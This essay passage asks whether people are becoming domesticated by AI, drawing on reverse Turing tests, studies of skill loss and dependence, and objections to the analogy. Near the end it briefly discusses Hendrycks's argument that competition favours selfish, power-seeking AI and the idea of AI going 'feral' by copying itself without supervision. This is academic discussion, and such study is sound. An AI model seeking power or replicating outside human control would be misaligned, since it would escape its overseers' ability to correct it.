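In *Becoming AI* (2025), an earlier lecture in the series, Jones worried that people were becoming more like machines. The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger had developed this idea at length in their book *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018). In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, they compare people with "simple machines", which are idealised, programmed and fully predictable. They argue that if people consistently behave like simple machines, something may be wrong with the environment that technology and society have built for them.

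Frischmann and Selinger want a world that leaves room for many kinds of life, because people reasonably disagree about what makes a life good. They defend the freedom to be "off", or not always connected, and freedom from "engineered determinism", in which people become fully predictable and programmable. They also regard humanity as a set of ideals that each generation inherits and can fail to pass on.

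To detect the change, Frischmann turned the Turing test round. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, and a machine passes if the judge takes it for a human. A reverse test checks whether a human is indistinguishable from a machine. Danaher (2016), in *Reverse Turing Tests*, explains the four versions:

- **Arithmetic:** a person who does long calculations quickly and without mistakes resembles a machine.
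- **Random numbers:** people asked to invent a random sequence tend to avoid repeats. Twenty tosses of a fair coin include four heads or four tails in a row about three times in four, but few people would dare to write that down.
- **Common sense:** people rely on shared, mostly unspoken knowledge of how the world works. Someone who follows a map app past obvious signs that she is going the wrong way has stopped using it.
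- **Rationality:** a machine can easily follow fixed preferences without wavering, while people are inconsistent and rely on rules of thumb.

Frischmann's *Human-focused Turing tests* emphasises common sense and rationality, because being good at arithmetic or understanding randomness does not make anyone less human. He concludes that if people seem machine-like in their common sense or rationality, there is good reason to examine both them and their environment. Such a result would justify investigation, but it would not prove that they had become less human.

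The rationality test could easily give false alarms. A pension scheme that enrols employees automatically gets them to save as a rational planner would, so by this test they look more machine-like, but most of them will be glad of the money. The common-sense test seems better, but chatbots now have a good deal of common sense, so it works only if "machine" means a simpler kind of machine.

In *Reversing Turing*, Frischmann describes an accidental trial. Annoyed by birthday greetings on Facebook, he changed his listed birthday to a random date in summer. When that date came, his inbox filled with good wishes again, including messages from two close relatives who knew his real birthday. They had apparently followed the site's prompt over their own knowledge. Two relatives are weak evidence, and one may have missed the error because they were busy. But the method is sound, and researchers could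 repeat it with a thousand volunteers, sending false prompts to people who know better and counting how many notice.

Frischmann's other example is the "I agree" button, which people click without reading the contract. Their behaviour is predictable, but reading forty pages that they can't change would waste their time. A person can click automatically because she has stopped thinking or because thinking would be pointless, and the click looks the same either way. In a review of the book, Nursing Clio (2018) shared its broad concern but had doubts about the details.

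Predictability is also different from domestication. Drivers stop at red lights very predictably but could drive well in a town without them, while a pet dog may be unpredictable and still need its owner. The reverse tests can show that people have adapted to a system, but not that they can't manage without it.

### What the claim needs

The domestication analogy holds only if people change to fit a system, depend on it and lose the ability to manage without it. The change must also last and spread through a population. Any one of these conditions may not be met even when the others are.

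| Condition | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to the system | People take up habits and wants that the software rewards, and keep to them when it is off | The software has changed to suit habits people already had |
| Dependence | When the system fails, people can't do things that matter to them | They manage with a paper map, a friend or a little more time |
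| Lost capacity | Users do worse without the system than they did before they had it, and worse than similar people who never used it | They do as well as ever |
| Persistence | The gap remains after months of practice without the system | It closes within days or weeks |
| Spread through a population | Ability falls across a whole town or age group, and newcomers don't acquire it | Only heavy users change, and others can still teach the skill |

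People can depend on a technology without losing the skills to do the work themselves. A hospital that keeps no paper records depends on its computers, even if its doctors could work perfectly well from paper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters is whether people can reverse a delegation in practice, whatever right they have to withdraw it. Backup systems, staff who still have the expertise and a rehearsed changeover all count against dependence. By this standard, a town could measure its dependence on route apps by switching them off for a morning and counting how many people arrive late.

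Asking people whether they are dependent on chatbots is easier, but less informative. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults associated dependence with habitual use, a feeling that their abilities were fading, and distress when chatbots were unavailable. Their distress matters in itself, but someone can be distressed without a chatbot and still cope, or feel calm because she has forgotten that she ever did the task herself.

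If a skill returns with practice, it was rusty rather than lost. Suppose drivers who have always used an app take 30 minutes to find an unfamiliar address without it, while similar drivers who never used one take 24. If the app users are down to 25 minutes after a month without it, they were mostly out of practice. If they still take 30 after six months of trying, they have lost some skill or never had it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and Rader, 2026) proposes a theory of how people lose and recover such capacities. The more complete the recovery, the worse the word "domestication" fits. The studies of doctors and GPS users give some evidence of loss, but a drop in performance can satisfy at most one of the conditions for domestication.

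AI-safety researchers call a related worry "enfeeblement". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of ability through countless small decisions to let AI do something, each of which makes acting independently slightly harder. This explains how people who use AI for convenience might come to depend on it without noticing. But small losses add up only if people don't recover between them, so occasional reliance on AI need not weaken an ability that people still use regularly.

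Researchers could study moral judgement by applying the switch-off test, which distinguishes a mentor from an adviser, to a whole age group. They might ask regular chatbot users to help a friend with a quarrel, with no phone in the room. It would be evidence of domestication if most of them couldn't reach a view they could explain, and evidence against it if they gave sensible advice and missed only the chatbot's speed.

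### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to the term is that people don't inherit a reliance on chatbots. Dogs are born different from wolves, but a baby born this year is no more suited to AI than one born in 1926. Lord and colleagues warn that selection is extremely hard to detect over less than 20,000 years, even where people may have evolved in response to domestication, as with adults' ability to digest milk. Recommenders and chatbots have existed for about one generation.

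People do inherit a culture, though, and a culture can lose a skill without any individual forgetting it. Suppose a town has 1,000 drivers, of whom 600 learned to find their way before route apps existed. Every year, 20 of those 600 stop driving and are replaced by 20 newcomers who have only ever used an app. After 30 years, none of the town's drivers can navigate unaided, although no driver ever lost the skill. A study that tracked individual drivers would find no decline.

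This reply defends the claim that the change can be passed on, but weakens the claim that it is permanent. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that cultural traits pass between members of the same generation as well as from parents to children. A driver who never learned to read a map can therefore still learn from a neighbour or a book, whereas training can't turn a spaniel into a wolf. Moral skills would be harder to recover, because people learn them partly by watching someone handle a difficult conversation well, and they may have no one to copy if nobody around them does that without a chatbot.

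Critics can also say that people, unlike caged birds, are free to stop using an assistant. But Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) conclude that opting out is difficult in practice, even if possible in principle, because those who refuse fall behind those who don't. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, they interviewed 36 graduate students who worked at an American university, all but one of whom used language models. Many kept using them despite worrying about errors, fading skills and what their colleagues would think.

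Suppose a student saves an afternoon a week by drafting with a chatbot. Once the other students do the same, her supervisor expects an extra paper a year and she loses the free afternoon. If she stops using the chatbot, she will miss her deadline. All the students might prefer the old arrangement, but none of them can restore it alone.

These were students at one university in a competitive profession, so their experience may not generalize well to people who use a chatbot to plan dinner. It also fits Jones's account badly, because the students checked the output, limited what they used it for and had to keep persuading themselves that the trade-off was acceptable. Pressure from rivals did more than comfort to keep them using the system, and people who remain that uneasy have not fully adapted their wants to it. Future students who have never written a thesis without AI might not be uneasy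 at all.

Users can also move to a competitor if one chatbot flatters too much or one map sends everyone past the school. This limits what a particular company can do to them, but switching does not make them less domesticated, just as a dog remains domesticated when it changes owners. Competition protects independence only if some competitors offer it, and a product that leaves its customers needing it less has a commercial disadvantage. Language courses and driving schools survive that disadvantage because people pay them to learn, whereas most people use a route app to reach a destination.

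The objection that people also depend on older tools is harder to answer. Frischmann acknowledges that the worry is as old as technology, since Socrates feared that writing would ruin people's memories. City dwellers already depend on farms, pipes and electricity that few of them could replace. If that dependence is enough to make them domesticated, it happened long before AI, and calling it domestication adds nothing new about chatbots. Otherwise, dependence on AI needs some further feature to count as domestication.

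Jones suggests a difference between AI and other tools. A violin goes back in its case, whereas AI appears in search, email and office software, and often offers a thought before the user has finished her own. He compares it to a river that reshapes its banks as well as carrying things away. But electricity is everywhere too, so ubiquity alone can't be the difference. Vallor's point about supervisors is a stronger reply, because AI can take over the judgement people need to decide how far to rely on it. Electricity doesn't do this, since a person who can't generate her own can still decide that her bills are too high.

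### When people domesticate AI

The last objection is that people also change the technology. Domestication theory, a tradition in the study of media and households, uses "domestication" to mean this. As Viana and colleagues summarise it, people acquire a device, give it a place, build it into their routines and let it express who they are. A family that bans phones at dinner and keeps the tablet in the kitchen has domesticated both. Viana and colleagues think language models are hard to domesticate because they keep changing, so users never finish the process.

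Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" in a more biological sense. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish, power-seeking AI as natural selection favours selfish animals. They reply that dog breeding is also selection, but breeders have mostly chosen gentle and obedient dogs. They count AI as domesticated so far because humans control its "reproduction" by deciding which systems to develop, approve and release. AI would go feral if it began copying itself without supervision. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for being lethal.

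People are not domesticated under this control-based test, because no AI decides who has children. The definition by Lord and colleagues leaves out control, so it more easily allows domestication to run in both directions. A farming village breeds wheat that can't survive without farmers, and the village comes to need the wheat to survive. In 1863, Samuel Butler imagined people in a similar relationship with machines. Writing as "Cellarius" in a New Zealand newspaper, he predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", as Osborne recounts in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

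People can therefore domesticate AI while AI, by analogy, domesticates people, but the two groups of people are not identical. A few companies decide which models to train and release. Their customers influence those decisions through the feedback loops behind recommenders and chatbots, which use what people click, rate and pay for. But a user who clicks on what the feed has taught her to like is not fully independent in her choices, as a breeder would be. A family that decides what the tablet is for has more say, as does a school that asks its supplier for a chatbot that gives hints instead of answers.
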